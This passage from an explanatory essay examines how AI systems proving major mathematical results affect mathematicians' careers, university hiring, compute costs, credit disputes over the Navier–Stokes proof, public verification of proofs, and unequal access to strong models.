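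Avigad thinks both kinds of teaching are at risk. Fewer students may enjoy mathematics if doing it comes to mean asking AI questions, and engineering departments may drop courses that teach students to do by hand what AI can do for them. The post-scarcity argument adds a further problem, because many people study engineering to get a job. If AI does the engineering, mathematicians will have fewer engineers to teach. Automation could therefore take away the income that supports professional mathematicians, even as it gives the bookkeeper time for mathematics.

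Avigad therefore takes little comfort from chess. Schools don't require children to play it from kindergarten onwards, and few people can make a living as chess tutors. Barak's comparison is good evidence that people will keep doing mathematics for pleasure, but much weaker evidence that anyone will pay them for it.

### Jobs and funding in 2026

Brandenberger and her co-authors, all at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics. They found that 69.9 percent of those who answered the question had become less likely, by their own account, to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3 percent expected to find it harder to get an academic post.

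The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also closed on 8 October, before the Riemann proof, and opinions may have shifted again since. One respondent feared that administrators would choose $2,000 of AI use over a postdoc costing $40,000 a year. Another thought AI might just as easily increase demand for mathematicians, since somebody has to keep up with it.

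There is little evidence about the jobs themselves. In autumn 2025, the US National Science Foundation launched a new institute for computer-aided mathematics, directed by Avigad, while cutting the budgets of all the institute's sister institutes. At Harvard, science departments are filling at least five posts during a hiring freeze because the dean tied the positions to AI (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026, *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*). AI didn't cause the freeze, which began in early 2025, before AI could do much research mathematics. But AI does seem to affect who gets hired despite the freeze.

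Ordinary positions still exist. In late August, the European Mathematical Society's *Jobs* page listed a postdoc in representation theory in Prague and a lectureship in Cork, among others. American universities do most of their academic hiring between autumn and spring, so the first full season since the Navier–Stokes result is still under way, and it is too early to know whether there are fewer jobs.

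AI companies have become a new source of income for mathematicians. Anthropic employs Alpöge, and Jacob Tsimerman announced he was joining OpenAI when he accepted a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, at the award ceremony. *Mathematics Domain Expert*, an advertisement on jobRxiv from the firm Mercor, offers senior mathematicians part-time work writing problems and reference proofs and reviewing the reasoning of AI models. Such jobs pay for expertise that universities spent years developing, and they may last only as long as companies still need it for their models.

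### Company computers and the credit for Navier–Stokes

OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes proof. One agent running day and night would need about a hundred years to do that much work. Abbes and Miller say people think the run cost millions of dollars. Each million would pay for a postdoc for 25 years at the $40,000 a year that the survey respondent mentioned. OpenAI also used models that nobody outside the company could have rented, so even a rich university couldn't have done the same.

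Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem with Alpöge for about a year, and they were close to a solution when OpenAI announced its own. In September, Live Science reported Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the two months before the announcement couldn't have influenced its model. Matt Baker says much of the press coverage left out two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had contributed key ideas.

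Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to settle the dispute, because a correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. Even if OpenAI did nothing wrong, the dispute gives mathematicians a reason to be careful about typing unpublished ideas into a company's software. Buckmaster's collaborator worked at Anthropic, so this was not simply a contest between a university and a company.

OpenAI's next large release used less computing. In October, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, after giving a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI estimates that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

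Collas objected to an earlier figure of about $2,000 per solved problem because it left out the cost of failed attempts. The same may be true here. If each of the 372 groups solved one problem, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per group rather than three. That would still be very little for a problem that people had failed to solve for years. Most universities could afford that much computing, but OpenAI hasn't said when it will release the model.

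### What people outside the companies can do

Anyone can check a published proof, however much it cost to find. In other sciences, Collas writes, researchers who want to test an AI company's claims usually have to ask the company for access. Rubinstein checked the whole Riemann proof on his university's computers by the day after its release, and published his scripts so that others could repeat the work. McBurnett, who doesn't claim to understand the mathematics, downloaded all the Lean proofs from OpenAI's October release and checked that they were consistent. Pagel reports that slightly under half of OpenAI's results this year came with Lean proofs. For the rest, readers have to rely on slower human checking, and OpenAI warned that some of the October manuscripts might contain errors.

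People outside the companies can also use strong models. Tao cites a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never put online. At least one of four AI systems, using models publicly available in May, produced an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. In July, the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin told ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a question about flows through networks, and kept pushing it until it found a counterexample to the hypothesis (The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*).

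This is a real gain for people without a university post, but some can afford it more easily than others. If the bookkeeper lived on the $9,600 dividend from the extreme scenario, spending $100 on one problem would take about 1 percent of her yearly income. Among the young researchers in the survey who used a paid subscription, 62 percent paid for at least part of it themselves, and only 23 percent had help from a department or university. One respondent feared a "class struggle" in the job market between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't. Abbes and Miller want governments to guarantee fair access. Without it, former Olympiad contestants from poorer countries, who already publish less than equally talented rivals, could fall further behind.

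Cheap AI helps amateur mathematicians much more with learning than with competing for credit, because their rivals have it too. An amateur who proves a theorem with a public model has shown that the model could do it, and someone with a better model may have proved it first. Amateurs who want to learn used to have trouble getting an expert to answer a question or read a proof. AI will now do both at any hour, though not always correctly.

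### Who might pay for human mathematicians

Barak gives several reasons to keep human mathematicians. They teach, and he thinks a society with very capable AI will need educated citizens for people to stay in control. They can also help make AI's discoveries understandable. Finally, research driven by curiosity has often had uses that nobody foresaw. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that number theory and relativity had no warlike purpose, and people later used them in cryptography and satellite navigation.

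The case for teaching and explaining is good as long as people do these things better than AI, or students prefer to learn from a person. Hardy's example is less convincing, because AI might find the unexpected uses as well. Barak answers that basic research often takes decades to prove useful, so nobody would know for a long time whether AI was a good enough replacement for curious people. That is a reason for caution, but a government that needs to save money this year may not accept it.

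Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told a meeting of mathematicians at OpenAI in August that, in the worst case, AI would produce so much advanced research that there would be little incentive to keep human experts, and human expertise in mathematics would disappear. He thinks this is unlikely but wants mathematicians to act now to prevent it. Governments could fund people to understand and teach what AI finds, and so could rich donors, reviving the patronage that supported Galileo.

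Amateurs don't need any of these payers. With enough income and free time, the bookkeeper could learn number theory, discuss it with people online and prove theorems for pleasure, even if a machine could prove them faster. Professional mathematicians also need someone to pay them for work that a machine can do.
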